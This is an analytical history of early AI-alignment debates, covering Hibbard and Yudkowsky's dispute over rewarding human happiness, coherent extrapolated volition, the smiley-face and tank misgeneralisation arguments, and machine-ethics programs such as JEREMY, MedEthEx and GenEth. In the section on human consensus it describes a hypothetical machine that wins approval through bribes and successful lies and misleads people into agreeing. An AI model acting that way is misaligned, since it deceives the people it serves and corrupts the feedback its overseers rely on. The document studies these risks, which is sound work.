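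Hibbard and Yudkowsky mostly talked past each other on the fourth objection. Hibbard said that intelligence requires not only Bayesian reasoning, the updating of probabilities on evidence, but also sensory experience and reinforcement learning. Yudkowsky replied that both emerge from Bayesian reasoning and compared "non-Bayesian reasoning" to a perpetual-motion machine, although Hibbard hadn't proposed to do without Bayesian reasoning.

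### From incomplete to wrong

In 2006 Yudkowsky was much harsher about the book. On 6 June he told Hibbard that it was "a legitimate example of what not to do" and that he no longer espoused its ideas. Hibbard said he was sure Yudkowsky had not repudiated everything in it. On 12 June Yudkowsky answered that he could not think offhand of any positive proposal in it that he would call correct, with the possible exception of a derivation of the value of information, though that was a standard result. He added that some of the book's criticisms of other methods still held, since "It is far easier to say what is wrong than what is right."

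The admission also helped Yudkowsky defend his right to quote Hibbard's 2001 column against Hibbard's wishes, because he could point out that he would have to accept the same treatment. But he had admitted as much before. In *Coherent Extrapolated Volition*, Yudkowsky (2004) wrote that his younger self didn't get the theory right on his first try, "not even close".

Yudkowsky (2008) recalled in *My Naturalistic Awakening* that his change of mind began with a short story, for which he invented a physical effect that narrowed the range of possible futures without involving a mind. He already had two other examples of things that narrow the future, human intelligence and natural selection, and the third led him to the general idea of an "optimization process". Until then he had pictured an AI as a mind with goals, and it had seemed sensible to say that such a mind might realise its goals weren't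 what its programmers had meant. This made no sense for a process that only steers towards whatever its utility function ranks highest.

This idea undermines the 2001 book, which relied on the machine drawing that conclusion about its programmers' intentions. In this account, though, Yudkowsky renounced an older design, from 1997, and did not name the book. He now thought the 1997 design would have wiped out humanity and filled space with unused tools. In *The Magnitude of His Own Folly*, Yudkowsky (2008) dated the realisation to late 2002 and said that it made him stop and admit he was not ready to write code.

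If the date is right, Hibbard's critique of May 2003 came too late to have started the change. Emil Gilliam had already come closer to identifying the fault. After Yudkowsky put a draft paper online in 2002, Gilliam asked whether Yudkowsky's picture of AI was too close to the human mind. Yudkowsky replied that engineers would find a completely alien mind too hard to build. By 2008 he regarded this reply as an excuse, but he credited the story, not Gilliam, with changing his mind.

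The evidence therefore suggests, though not strongly, that Yudkowsky changed his mind mainly through his own reasoning, and that outside criticism at most made him more ready to do so. He was writing six years later and warned that he was unsure of the order of events, and a commenter remembered the change happening about a year earlier than the date he gave. In May 2003, after that date, he was still publicly calling the book incomplete rather than mistaken.

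Yudkowsky's standard of proof had also risen. In *Technical definitions of FAI*, a message to SL4 in January 2005, he asked for a technical model of the machine that placed essentially all of its probability on Friendly outcomes. The machine even had to survive a single flipped bit. A design that specified behaviour but not how to compute it could not meet that standard.

### Coherent extrapolated volition

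The 2004 essay covered only what the machine should aim for, not how to build it. Yudkowsky thought that choosing a good aim was harder than keeping the aim stable while the machine rewrote itself, but easier than designing a framework for aims that didn't automatically kill everyone. The 2001 design had traced the machine's goal to its programmers, and the 2004 design drew it from all of humanity. Judged by the source of the goal, the new design replaced the old one, although Yudkowsky saw the foundations of the new idea in his earlier work.

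By a person's "volition" he meant roughly what the person would choose with better information. Fred wants a diamond and asks for box A, but the diamond is in box B. Someone who hands him box A has done what he asked without helping him. Coherent extrapolated volition applies this thought to everyone at once:

1. The machine models every living person's mind in as much detail as it needs.
2. It estimates what each person would want if they knew more, thought faster and were closer to the person they wish to be. It also models how people would influence one another as they matured.
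3. It works out how far to trust each estimate. The estimate is weaker if the person's future wishes are unpredictable ("spread") or contradictory ("muddle"), or if the result would be hard to explain to the person today ("distance").
4. It looks for wishes on which people strongly agree and which few strongly oppose. A firm preference held by 10% of humanity might outweigh a weak and muddled one held by 60%, and preventing something takes less agreement than bringing it about.
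5. It acts where it finds agreement and otherwise leaves the choice open. If it can't find enough agreement to work with, it must fail visibly and safely without forcing an answer.
6. If the extrapolated wishes favour a different procedure, it rewrites or replaces itself.

Suppose Ana, Omar and Lena are the only people in the world, and they live beside a marsh where people often catch a fever.

| Person | Wish today | What the extrapolation changes | Extrapolated wish |
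|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | Drain the marsh, because she blames its bad air for the fever | She learns that mosquitoes carry the fever | Remove the mosquitoes |
| Omar | Leave the marsh alone, because he fishes there | He learns that its mosquitoes are making his children ill | Remove the mosquitoes and keep the fish |
| Lena | Drain the marsh, to ruin Omar | She becomes less spiteful, as she has long wished to be | Remove the mosquitoes |

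If the three voted today, draining the marsh would win two to one. After extrapolation, all three want the mosquitoes gone and nobody wants to harm the fish, so the machine removes the mosquitoes and leaves the marsh. Ana would agree at once if someone explained the fever to her, so hers is a short-distance extrapolation. Lena would take longer to persuade. Her case resembles Yudkowsky's example of Fred, who wants to kill a man out of a hatred he hopes to outgrow.

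Their wishes only partly converge. Ana wants an orchard on the far bank and Omar wants a jetty there, and no amount of learning would change what either of them wants. Lena might come to prefer either. The machine finds no agreement about the bank and leaves the decision to them.

Two days after writing the scheme, Yudkowsky decided that he had confused a method for asking humanity what it wants with a description of a pleasant place to live. The rules in the fourth step mostly described such a place. If the machine began with a rule requiring compromise, people might have to compromise even over whether to abolish that rule. He printed the correction beside the original and added, "For all I know, I may scrap coherent extrapolated volition entirely in 2005." He did not credit the repair to a critic.

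### What if the majority is cruel?

Yudkowsky ended the essay with questions people had already asked him. Christian Rovner was uneasy that a majority might coerce everyone else. Yudkowsky had raised the same fear, supposing that 80% of humanity might turn out selfish even after extrapolation and vote to exclude the other 20%. He called this "a real possibility" but declined to rule it out with a bill of rights. He argued that programmers who wrote one in would be taking over the world, and that if he drew up ten rights he would get at least three wrong.

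Yudkowsky offered an off switch instead. The programmers could refuse to start the machine, or could appoint a "Last Judge" to look at the predicted outcome and answer only yes or no, but they could not adjust the outcome to their taste. He conceded the objection but kept the design because he thought the obvious remedies would make a few programmers' opinions permanently binding.

Yudkowsky used a similar argument against starting from each individual's volition separately. A collective procedure can later hand power to individuals, but individuals who each control only their own share can't redesign the whole arrangement. He also worried that the mind of a six-month-old, extrapolated alone, might show no wish to become an adult human.

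These are good reasons for caution about permanent rules, but they don't make the procedure neutral. Someone still has to decide what "knew more" means, how far to extrapolate and whose minds to include at the start. Yudkowsky accepted this, writing, "The decision to hand decisions to humanity is still a decision." He hoped that different reasonable starting points would lead to much the same result, or at least to results people could happily live with.

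Samantha Atkins suggested that a rare individual might have a better vision than the collective. Yudkowsky replied that the machine could identify the wise only by starting from people's own judgements of wisdom, as his proposal already did. He left another problem open, writing, "Ask me again about this problem in a year." The problem was that an accurate enough model of a person might itself be a person, and forbidding such models might distort the extrapolation.

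He also tried to limit speculation on SL4 about what humanity's extrapolated volition would choose. Anyone who wanted to speculate had to donate to the institute first, at $10 for 48 hours or $1,000 for a pass until the Singularity. Pointing out problems remained free. He feared that people would argue about politics and neglect the technical work, but the rule also meant that they had to pay to discuss whether people's wishes would converge.

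### Hibbard's second critique and later alternatives

When Hibbard criticised the new theory in December 2005, he again raised political objections. He expected the United States government to seize the project of any small group that came close to success. He also asked what would happen if people's wishes failed to converge and the machine shut down, since other groups could still build machines with other goals. The 2004 essay has no good answer to this. Yudkowsky had argued that cautious and fair-minded designers would have little to fight over, but that is no help against a designer who is neither cautious nor fair-minded. In June 2006 Yudkowsky was still dismissing Hibbard's view that the main issue was political.

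The essay also left open how to guide the machine while it was learning, a gap Yudkowsky had acknowledged in 2003. Hibbard suspected the institute hoped to avoid the question by building an optimizer that needed no reinforcement learning. He doubted this could work, because known examples of intelligence in nature depend on such learning.

Some of Hibbard's newer objections were weaker. He accused Yudkowsky of imagining a final state of history, but Yudkowsky had called the procedure an "initial dynamic" and did not expect people to use it forever. Hibbard also invoked Gödel's theorem against the institute's plan to prove that a machine would keep its goal. The theorem shows that any consistent formal system rich enough for arithmetic leaves some true statements unprovable, but it doesn't show that the statement about the machine's goal would be one of them.

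He made a better point when he asked why Yudkowsky's machine would recognise a scream if other machines couldn't recognise a smile. Yudkowsky had mocked machines that mistook smiley faces for happiness, yet he wrote that his own machine would change the rules if people screamed. He probably meant the scream as a figure of speech for an objection that the machine predicts from its model of people's minds. But the machine would still have to build that model from evidence, and the essay did not explain how.

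Hibbard thought the two proposals were similar because both predict people's reactions, combine them and give extra weight to the negative ones. But his design treats a refusal only as a sign of unhappiness, while Yudkowsky's lets a strong objection from people's wiser selves block a plan. A machine that extrapolates from people as they were when it started also gains nothing by making them easier to please.

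Goertzel proposed aggregating people's actual wishes instead. This avoids having to predict what wiser people would want, and the risk that a machine overrules everyone based on the wishes of hypothetical selves. But people's mistakes would still affect the result. In the marsh example, a machine that simply counted wishes would drain the marsh because Ana is wrong about the air and Lena hates Omar. A more careful method might find a compromise, but it would still start from Ana's error and Lena's hatred.

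Yudkowsky kept his proposal, coherent extrapolated volition, past 2005. In June 2006 he wrote to Hibbard about how a machine might classify smiles, and said that the argument led to coherent extrapolated volition once one asked how people would label the examples if they knew more or thought faster. Nick Tarleton restated the proposal in 2010. By then, other researchers were working on formal versions of value learning.

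## 2006 to 2008: the dispute over smiley faces

By 5 June 2006, Yudkowsky had asked readers of several mailing lists to check two draft chapters for mistakes. The chapters were for *Global Catastrophic Risks*, a book that the philosopher Nick Bostrom was editing with Milan Ćirković, and one was to be the new standard introduction to Friendly AI. In section 6.2, Yudkowsky quoted the paragraph about hard-wiring the recognition of happiness from Hibbard's 2001 column. He used it as his example of a technical failure, his term for a program that runs exactly as its programmers wrote it but doesn't do what they think it does.

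Yudkowsky's argument starts from the fact that more than one rule can fit the same examples. Suppose engineers train a neural network to tell smiling human faces from frowning ones. The network adjusts the connections between its many small units until its answers match the engineers' labels. The engineers don't know which rule it has learned, and it might class a tiny picture of a smiley face with a smiling person. Yudkowsky asked whether a superintelligence hard-wired to such code would leave the galaxy "tiled with tiny molecular pictures of smiley-faces". He had made much the same point with mannequins in 2003, including the warning that such a machine would appear to work until it gained enough power. The new version named Hibbard and was going into a book.

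### The tank story

Yudkowsky supported the argument with a story. The US Army wants a network that can spot camouflaged tanks. Researchers take 100 photographs of tanks among trees and 100 of trees alone, train the network on half of each set and hold back the rest. The network then sorts the remaining photographs perfectly, but when the Pentagon runs its own tests, it does no better than chance. The researchers had photographed the tanks on cloudy days and the empty forest on sunny ones, so the network has learned to recognise the weather. Testing it on the held-back photographs did not expose the problem because they had the same flaw.

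The events in the tank story probably never happened. In *The Neural Net Tank Urban Legend*, the pseudonymous writer Gwern collected versions published since 1992 and found that they differ on almost everything, including whose tanks they were and whether the sun was shining on the tanks or on the empty forest. None of the versions can be traced to a first-hand report.

In 1962 and 1963, Laveen Kanal and colleagues at Philco-Ford built a system to find tanks in aerial photographs. Kanal recalled that it worked well enough that the Army agency funding it classified the final reports. Edward Fredkin, a computer scientist, told Yudkowsky in a 2013 email that he had attended a talk on tank detection about half a century earlier and had suggested at the end that the network had only learned to tell bright pictures from dim ones. Gwern thinks that people repeated Fredkin's suggestion until they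 came to treat it as a finding.

Yudkowsky added a note to the chapter saying that the story might be apocryphal and that he could not find a first-hand report. Hibbard apparently believed the story, since he wrote of "the US Army's primitive neural network experiments" and objected only to the comparison.

The logic of Yudkowsky's argument doesn't depend on the story, but the story makes such failures look more complete than they usually are. Gwern cites a 2011 study by Torralba and Efros, who tested image classifiers on photographs from collections not used in training. In one case, accuracy at recognising cars fell from 57% to 36%, which is a serious loss, but the classifier had still learned something about cars.

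### Hibbard's complaints

Hibbard replied to the draft on 5 June. He complained first that he had never proposed neural networks like the Army's, so Yudkowsky was confusing his idea with a different one and explaining how that one failed. Yudkowsky answered the next day that the problem applied to supervised learning in general, and that a network the size of a galaxy would have made the same mistake with the same photographs. He added that a designer who has published no mathematics can always say that his algorithm won't have the problem. He would have preferred to criticise AIXI, Marcus Hutter's mathematical definition of an ideal reinforcement-learning agent, because it was exact enough to rule out that reply, but explaining it would have taken too much space.

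Hibbard was right about the wording. The passage Yudkowsky quoted names no algorithm, and anyone who read about the Army's network straight afterwards could easily conclude that Hibbard had chosen one like it. But the objection applies to anything that learns from labelled examples, so this doesn't answer it. On 15 June, Hibbard explained that by "supervised learning" he had meant reinforcement learning in which outside trainers supply the reward. That is not the usual meaning, and he still faces the same difficulty, because trainers can reward correct answers only about cases that have come up.

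Hibbard's second complaint was that Yudkowsky had assumed a poor implementation. He argued that once people can build a superintelligence, they will also be able to build a recogniser more accurate than any human, and that tiny molecular pictures "certainly" won't fool it. Yudkowsky replied that, by the same reasoning, he could claim that Friendly AI needs only a computer program and call the choice of program an implementation issue.

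Hibbard presented this as a correction of a misreading, but his column doesn't fully support him. In it he proposed that "relatively simple machines" learn to recognise happiness, so a reader could fairly suppose that the recogniser would be much less capable than the machine that relied on it. By the test for telling a clarification from a repair, the recogniser of superhuman accuracy is closer to a repair.

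Hibbard also complained that Yudkowsky was attacking an idea Hibbard had replaced in 2004, when he let the recogniser keep learning. Yudkowsky didn't think the revision changed anything important, and the two went on to argue about whether the old quotation was fair.

### A machine both brilliant and stupid

On 7 June, Hibbard asked Yudkowsky whether he was claiming that reinforcement learning must fail to produce intelligence, or that it can produce intelligence but must then fail to be friendly. He thought that the tank story showed a failure of intelligence, while the smiley-face scenario required a machine that was intelligent in general but had an absurdly unintelligent part for recognising people.

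Hibbard made this point more sharply on the web page he made for his reply. He objected that the machine in Yudkowsky's scenario was intelligent enough to control the galaxy yet couldn't tell a smiley face from a human face, and he took this as evidence of "Yudkowsky's preference for drama over reason". He also pointed out that even a simple neural network can be trained to tell the two apart.

Yudkowsky answered on 12 June that he was talking about friendliness. He also thought that reinforcement learning was inadequate for intelligence. Hibbard later objected that this made the question of friendliness moot, since an unintelligent machine isn't a threat. But someone can consistently doubt that a design will work and warn about what would happen if it did.

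In the message, which Hibbard also keeps online, Yudkowsky then denied that his machine was stupid. He distinguished two abilities that Hibbard had treated as one. The first is telling two pictures apart, which a machine can do trivially by checking whether their pixels are identical. The second is sorting pictures into good and bad examples, and the pictures alone don't determine which class each belongs to. A superintelligence would easily distinguish a molecular smiley from a smiling person, but it might still classify both as good examples.

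### The two datasets

Yudkowsky illustrated this with two sets of data. The machine is trained on the first, which contains three smiles, marked as good examples, and twelve other things, marked as bad ones (six dogs, three cats, two boats and a car). It encounters the second after it has become a superintelligence. That set contains two more smiles, eight more animals and boats, three galaxies, two nanofactories (machines that build things molecule by molecule) and three smiley faces.

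Hibbard would want the machine to accept the two new smiles and reject everything else. But a machine that also accepts the three smiley faces has made no mistake on its training data. Neither dataset shows which sorting is right, because the second has no labels and the first has no smiley faces. Yudkowsky concluded that the designer must give the machine more information before it starts sorting.

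Yudkowsky improved the example in an August 2008 blog post, *Magical Categories*. He replaced the dogs with frowns, so the training data now had three smiles as good examples and eight bad examples, four of which were frowns. The change matters because a machine trained on the 2006 data could have learned simply to detect human faces. The table below compares three rules it might learn.

| Rule the machine might learn | Fits the 2006 training data? | Fits the 2008 training data? | Accepts a molecular smiley? |
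|---|---|---|---|
| "It is a human face" | Yes | No, because it accepts frowns | No |
| "It has an upturned mouth" | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| "It is a living person smiling" | Yes | Yes | No |

Better training data eliminate the first rule but can't distinguish between the other two. Hibbard could have added smiley faces as bad examples, and his remark about simple networks suggests that he would have. This would have eliminated the second rule but left others, such as one that accepts the tiny, very realistic sculpture of a face that Yudkowsky mentioned in the post. The trainers have to think of each case in advance, and a superintelligence can produce things they never imagined.

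The number of possible rules is enormous. If there are $N$ possible pictures and the trainers have labelled $n$ of them, the number of ways to sort all the pictures that agree with every label is

$$2^{N-n}.$$

A black-and-white picture of two pixels by two can take 16 forms, so there are $2^{16}$, or 65,536, ways to sort these pictures into accepted and rejected. After the trainers have labelled ten of the pictures, 64 ways remain. For any picture they haven't labelled, 32 of these accept it and 32 reject it, so the labels alone give no guidance. In the 2008 post Yudkowsky considered pictures of 256 pixels by 256, which can take $2^{65,536}$ forms, so any realistic number of labels would leave almost all of them unlabelled.

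A learner must therefore prefer some rules to others before it sees any data. Researchers call this preference its inductive bias, and a common one is to favour simple rules. More computing power lets a machine search the rules faster, but gives it no information about which one the designer intended.

The objection that the machine must be both brilliant and stupid fails because Hibbard's design has one part that judges what counts as happiness and other parts that work out how to get it. Those other parts can do their job brilliantly whatever the first part accepts, just as an excellent chess program would become excellent at losing if somebody reversed its scoring.

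But the argument doesn't show that a machine would choose the smiley faces. The same arithmetic applies to a child who has seen three dogs and recognises a fourth. Children manage this because they have the right sort of bias, and a machine might have it too. To predict smiley faces, Yudkowsky would have needed some account of the learner's bias. Hibbard hadn't specified one, so Yudkowsky could show only that the design left the outcome open.

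Uncertainty about the outcome is still a serious fault in a machine that maximises its score. Suppose a recogniser is wrong about one picture in a million. That would be excellent for sorting holiday photographs, and far better than the result in the car test, where performance fell from 57% to 36%. But a machine that can make anything will search for the easiest thing to make that scores well, rather than meeting pictures at random. If that thing happens to be the recogniser's one mistake, the machine will make it in vast numbers. A single error that is easy to produce is enough for the objection to hold, so the objection is stronger than it appears from the tank story.

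### Would it learn the human consensus?

Hibbard made his best argument of the exchange in his reply of 15 June. He argued, as he also did against the molecular speakers, that an intelligent machine rewarded for agreeing with people would learn to sort things as they do. He granted that people disagree about borderline cases, but saw a very clear consensus that a molecular smiley face is not a human being.

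The 2004 design addresses the two datasets directly. Yudkowsky had said that the designer must supply some information the training examples lack, and in this design people keep supplying it. When the first smiley face appears, someone can tell the machine that it doesn't count. In Yudkowsky's example, the machine stops learning from people when training ends, so the example fits the 2001 column much better than the 2004 design Hibbard was now defending.

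However, people have to see the new case before the machine acts on it at scale. Yudkowsky had argued in his first reply that correction would come too late for a superintelligence, because a vast number of smiley faces would outweigh people's "frantic frowns". Hibbard did not explain how the design would make the machine wait for an answer.

The machine also has to know whose agreement counts. The molecular speakers raise the same problem as the smiley faces, with agreement in place of happiness. Hibbard answered that there is "pretty unanimous consensus" about what is human. That is true today, but in his own list of conditions he expected people to evolve and perhaps become superintelligences, and people would probably not all agree about those cases. Yudkowsky's example in *Magical Categories* was Terri Schiavo, a severely brain-damaged American whose life support was the subject of a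 bitter public dispute. He argued that a machine could not learn from any set of pictures of living and dead people from ancient Greece whether switching off her life support was murder, because nobody in ancient Greece had faced the question.

Hibbard supported the consensus argument with a more general one. He held that human brains work by reinforcement learning, and people sort things as other people do, so a superintelligent reinforcement learner would sort them that way too. This doesn't follow, because Hibbard had stressed in the same message that reinforcement learning is a way of stating a problem that many kinds of algorithm can solve, among which he counted natural selection and the scientific method. If the category is that broad, we can infer little about its other members from how human brains sort things. Yudkowsky's tank story has the opposite weakness, since one failed network,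 even if it had existed, would not show that every learner must fail.

Some commenters on Yudkowsky's 2008 post were also unconvinced by the smiley-face example. One, writing anonymously, accepted the general point but called the example one of the stupidest Yudkowsky could have chosen, and suggested instead a machine that puts a contentment drug in the water supply. Shane Legg, an AI researcher, thought that a goal of maximising happy faces was clearly too shallow, but that the ability to form "reliable deep abstractions" might be the key to intelligence. On this view, a machine that could take over the galaxy would have no trouble understanding what a smile expresses.

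In the same discussion, Yudkowsky granted much of this and raised a better objection than the one about molecular speakers. He wrote that an intelligent machine would certainly learn what people approve of, because it would need to predict their behavior. But the category it found useful would include bribes and successful lies, since these also win approval. The machine would have no reason to work out what people would approve of if they knew the facts, because the people it was dealing with didn't know them.

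A machine could mislead real people into agreeing, and a recogniser trained on their agreement would learn from it. This could happen even if the machine never mistook anything for a human being. Hibbard's appeal to consensus offers no protection here, because the consensus itself is wrong. Whether a machine that understands what people want could be made to act on it remained in dispute long after 2008.

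*Magical Categories* raises another objection, which would apply even if the machine learned exactly which facial expressions Hibbard would call smiles. Yudkowsky thought the machine would then fix people's faces into permanent smiles and start copying them. This is a fair warning about rewarding smiles, but it only partly applies to Hibbard, who had proposed rewarding happiness and using faces as only part of the evidence for it. By 2005 he had moved on to long-term life satisfaction, for which a paralysed smile would be hardly any evidence.

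### Was it fair to quote the 2001 column?

Yudkowsky had explained on 6 June how he came to choose Hibbard. The book's editors wanted him to quote named people who held the views he was attacking. Most of the people he had in mind had expressed those views in conversation or on mailing lists, and he didn't think it right to hold "emails composed in thirty minutes" to the standard of a journal article. So he read Hibbard's book online, then searched Hibbard's articles for a passage that made the same point.

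Hibbard asked Yudkowsky to quote the 2004 paper instead. Yudkowsky refused, saying that no paragraph in it would introduce the idea as clearly to an outsider. He added that his purpose was to use a published mistake to warn readers, not to present Hibbard's current views. He asked whether Hibbard would have objected to the same quotation if it had come with praise.

Yudkowsky and Hibbard did settle a few things. Before answering any of the complaints, Yudkowsky offered to print a footnote saying that Hibbard thought the criticism misdirected, with a link to Hibbard's reply. Hibbard accepted with thanks and put up a page for the link. He also gave up hard-wired recognition and adopted Yudkowsky's wording about classifying as humans do, though his reason for dropping hard-wiring was unrelated to smiley faces. He thought a superintelligence might realise that people would be happier in other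 physical forms and modify itself to keep recognising them in those forms, so it was better to design in the relearning from the start. Yudkowsky noticed that Hibbard showed no alarm about the old design, and he was right not to take the change as agreement.

The chapter appeared in 2008 as Yudkowsky's *Artificial intelligence as a positive and negative factor in global risk*. He kept the quotation, the tanks and the smiley faces. He also kept his promise in the footnote, where he linked to both sides of the argument, reported that Hibbard considered the 2001 proposal superseded, and described the two-layer design of 2004 in a sentence. Hibbard had asked for more, but this was fair treatment, because published ideas remain open to criticism and the footnote let readers see that Hibbard had changed his.

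*Magical Categories* was less fair. Yudkowsky mentioned the 2004 revision near the end and linked to the exchange, but he told readers they had already got the important parts. They hadn't seen the consensus argument, which was Hibbard's main reply to the two datasets, or his statement that he had repudiated hard-wiring. The sentence Yudkowsky set out to dissect, about not assuming a poor implementation, came from Hibbard's first email of June 2006. Two years earlier, he had said emails should not have to meet the standard of published work. He also used Hibbard to illustrate how unsuited most people were to the subject, and a commenter complained that this belittling tone made it harder for anyone to think clearly.

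Yudkowsky also misdescribed where the column had appeared. He called its publisher a "peer-reviewed AI journal" on 6 June 2006, and a peer-reviewed journal again on 12 June and in *Magical Categories*. It was the graphics newsletter *Computer Graphics*, which was certainly not an AI journal. Newsletter columns aren't normally refereed, and there is no sign that this one was. Hibbard didn't correct the description in either of his later replies, perhaps because it flattered him. The mistake doesn't affect the argument about machines, but it weakens Yudkowsky's case for singling Hibbard out, which rested on the higher standard that authors expect of journal papers. In the 2008 post, Yudkowsky also used the description to show that he was not attacking a straw man, though Hibbard's book would have been enough to show that.

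Yudkowsky used the example again in *Complex Value Systems in Friendly AI*, published in 2011 in the proceedings of a conference on artificial general intelligence. The paper's reference list includes the 2001 column and a message from Hibbard to SL4, but omits the 2004 paper. It also dates the message to 2004 instead of June 2006, so a reader could think that Hibbard had defended hard-wired recognition in the year he replaced it. In the longer version of the paper, Yudkowsky repeated the prediction about smiley faces and wrote that, as far as he knew, Hibbard "has still not abandoned his proposal". Hibbard had indeed told him in 2006 that he still wanted machines to be rewarded for human happiness, but he had added in the same message that he no longer wanted the recognition of happiness to be hard-wired. Yudkowsky's sentence omits this change.

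## 2004 to 2014: machines that reason from duties, cases and rules

Academic machine ethicists worked on much less capable machines than the ones Hibbard and Yudkowsky argued about. They wrote programs to advise a doctor whose patient refuses treatment, or to stop an armed robot from firing on a funeral. But they faced some of the same problems, especially how to extend a few agreed examples to cases nobody had foreseen.

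### Adding up pleasure

Michael Anderson, a computer scientist, and Susan Leigh Anderson, a philosopher, started with utilitarianism because it already treats ethics as arithmetic. With Chris Armen they wrote a program called JEREMY, after Jeremy Bentham, a utilitarian who measured consequences in pleasure and displeasure. Anderson, Anderson and Armen (2006), in *An Approach to Computing Ethics*, explained how it works. The user lists the possible actions and the people each one affects, then estimates how much pleasure or displeasure each person would feel and how likely this is. JEREMY turns the first estimate into a number $p$ from −2 to 2 and the second into a number $q$, which is 0.8, 0.5 or 0.2. The score of an action is

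$$\sum_i p_i q_i,$$

where $i$ runs over the people affected, and the program recommends the action with the highest score.

Anderson and colleagues thought a machine might follow this theory better than a person could, because it would calculate strictly and favour nobody. They gave the theory up anyway, since most ethicists believe it allows people to violate an individual's rights whenever doing so produces a higher total.

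In *There is no ‘I’ in ‘Robot’* (2009), the philosopher Christopher Grau developed this objection for robots. He considered a doctor who kills one healthy but lonely person and uses the organs to save five others. With some plausible inputs, JEREMY would recommend the killing. Suppose the victim's loss is very displeasurable and very likely, which scores −1.6, and each patient's gain scores +1.6. Killing then totals −1.6 + 8 = 6.4. If the doctor refuses, the healthy person's mildly pleasant life adds 0.8 and the five patients subtract 8, for a total of −7.2.

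Grau didn't think every objection to utilitarian people applies to utilitarian robots. In the film *I, Robot*, a robot saves a policeman with a 45% chance of survival instead of a girl with an 11% chance. A utilitarian could defend saving the girl if her survival were worth more than about four times as much as his, but the policeman seems to resent that the robot calculated at all. Grau connected this with the philosopher Bernard Williams's remark that a man has "one thought too many" if he needs an impartial reason to save his wife instead of a stranger. Utilitarianism asks people to set aside the attachments that make their lives their own, but a robot doesn't need to have such attachments. Grau suggested that it may be wrong to give a robot any if it would then have to suppress them.

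The objection about the organ donor is different because it concerns the person acted upon. Grau agreed with John Rawls that other people's gains do not cancel one person's suffering, no matter who does the calculation. He concluded that robots should not treat humans on utilitarian principles, and that a utilitarian machine would be a poor adviser for people whose acts affect others. He allowed that robots without individual identities might treat one another that way.

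JEREMY did advise people, but Grau named a different project, the Utilibot, and there is no sign that he changed the Andersons' minds. He published the first journal version of his paper in 2006, in the same magazine issue as the Andersons' paper, which doesn't cite him. Both sides also had papers at the 2005 symposium, and the title AAAI lists for the Andersons' paper already mentions two ethical theories. The Andersons did replace their design, but they did so in response to an old objection in moral philosophy, and they credited the new approach to W. D. Ross, who had published it in 1930. They certainly knew Grau's argument later, since he thanked Susan Anderson for comments and the couple included his expanded paper in a book they were editing.

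### Learning how to weigh duties

Ross held that people have several duties, such as keeping promises and avoiding harm, and that any of them can give way to a stronger one. He offered no method beyond intuition for deciding which is stronger. Anderson and colleagues objected that this lets people rationalise whatever they feel like doing. They proposed to collect cases on which ethicists agree and have a program find a rule that fits their verdicts.

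MedEthEx, a medical adviser program, deals with one dilemma, whether a health worker should accept a competent adult's refusal of treatment or try again to change the patient's mind. The relevant duties are avoiding harm, doing good and respecting the patient's autonomy. Someone scores each action on each duty, from −2 for a serious violation to +2 for the fullest satisfaction.

In the first training case, a patient refuses an antibiotic because of long-standing religious beliefs, although it would almost certainly cure a deadly infection. The experts' answer is to accept the refusal.

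| Action | Avoiding harm | Doing good | Respecting autonomy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accept | −2 | −2 | +2 |
| Try again | +2 | +2 | −1 |
| Accept minus try again | −4 | −4 | +3 |

MedEthEx learns from the differences in the last row. It uses inductive logic programming, a method that searches for logical rules covering every positive example and no negative one. It learned the rule below from four training cases and four more made by swapping the right and wrong actions. Under this rule, one action is preferable to another if its differences reach all the minimums in at least one row.

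| Row | Avoiding harm | Doing good | Respecting autonomy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | any | any | 3 |
| 2 | −1 | −3 | −1 |
| 3 | 1 | any | −2 |
| 4 | any | 3 | −2 |

Accepting the religious patient's refusal satisfies the first row. If he instead refuses the same antibiotic because of a false rumour that it is poisonous, his decision is no longer fully autonomous, so accepting it scores +1 for autonomy instead of +2. The differences in favour of trying again are now 4, 4 and −2, which satisfy the third row, so the advice changes to trying again. Together, the rows mean that the health worker should challenge a refusal only if it is less than fully autonomous and accepting it would either fail to prevent harm or deprive the patient of a large improvement in quality of life.

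The Andersons and Armen argued that no set of fixed weights could express such a rule, and their own training cases prove it. Let the weights on the three duties be $n$, $b$ and $a$, all positive. The religious patient's case requires

$$3a > 4(n+b).$$

In another case, a cancer patient refuses further chemotherapy because he has convinced himself that he is free of cancer. The right answer is to try again to change his mind. The score differences are 2, 2 and −2, so $n + b$ must be more than $a$. But then $4(n+b)$ is more than $4a$, so $3a$ would have to be more than $4a$, which is impossible. The proof depends on the scoring. If the designers had given a fully autonomous refusal +10 instead of +2, a weighted sum could have reproduced all the verdicts.

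The dilemma has 18 possible cases. Four of them were enough to settle the other 14, which Anderson and colleagues took as support for their method. But the 18 cases fall into only four groups. In nine, the refusal is fully autonomous and the worker should always accept it. Of the other nine, there are two where the worker should still accept, six where the worker should try again because it prevents some harm, and one where trying again only brings a large benefit. The result is less impressive than it sounds because the four training cases include exactly one from each group, and a less fortunate choice could have missed one.

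Whoever enters the scores also has to make most of the difficult ethical judgements. A refusal isn't fully autonomous if it comes from pain, pressure, misunderstanding or "irrational fears". Someone has to decide that a patient who refuses medicine because of a religious ban is acting on a settled conviction, and that one who refuses it because of a rumour about its safety is mistaken. After that, the rule adds little. MedEthEx's interface helps by asking questions drawn from ethicists' knowledge, but then the people who write the questions are making the judgement.

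### GenEth and the agreement of experts

Anderson and Anderson (2014) removed one limitation of the medical adviser, which started with a fixed list of duties. Their program, *GenEth*, starts with no duties and adds them as needed when an ethicist describes cases and says which features matter. If two cases have identical scores but opposite verdicts, the program reports a contradiction, and the ethicist must find a feature that distinguishes them or use a finer scale. Critics probably did not prompt this change, because the 2006 article already included plans to extend the method to other duties and fields.

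One GenEth example concerns a car that can take control from its driver. The car should take over if the driver keeps drifting out of an otherwise empty lane, but not if the driver is speeding to a hospital with a passenger. From six such cases, GenEth learned a rule with five alternative conditions. For example, an action is preferable if it does at least one point better at staying in lane, or at least one point better at preventing imminent harm to people.

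These conditions can conflict. Suppose a driver swerves out of the lane to avoid a child who has run into the road. Taking control and steering back would be better for staying in lane but much worse for the child. The published rule therefore ranks taking control above leaving the driver alone, and also the reverse. In 2006 the Andersons had put consistency first among the qualities of a good ethical theory.

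Anderson and Anderson could fairly answer that they had warned six cases don't cover everything, and that an ethicist could add the child as a seventh. The program would then tighten the rule. But somebody has to think of the child first, which is the difficulty Yudkowsky had raised about smiling faces. In 2006 the Andersons were content to treat a new case as positive until a counterexample turned up. That is reasonable for a program that advises a doctor, who can ignore bad advice, but much less so for one that controls a car.

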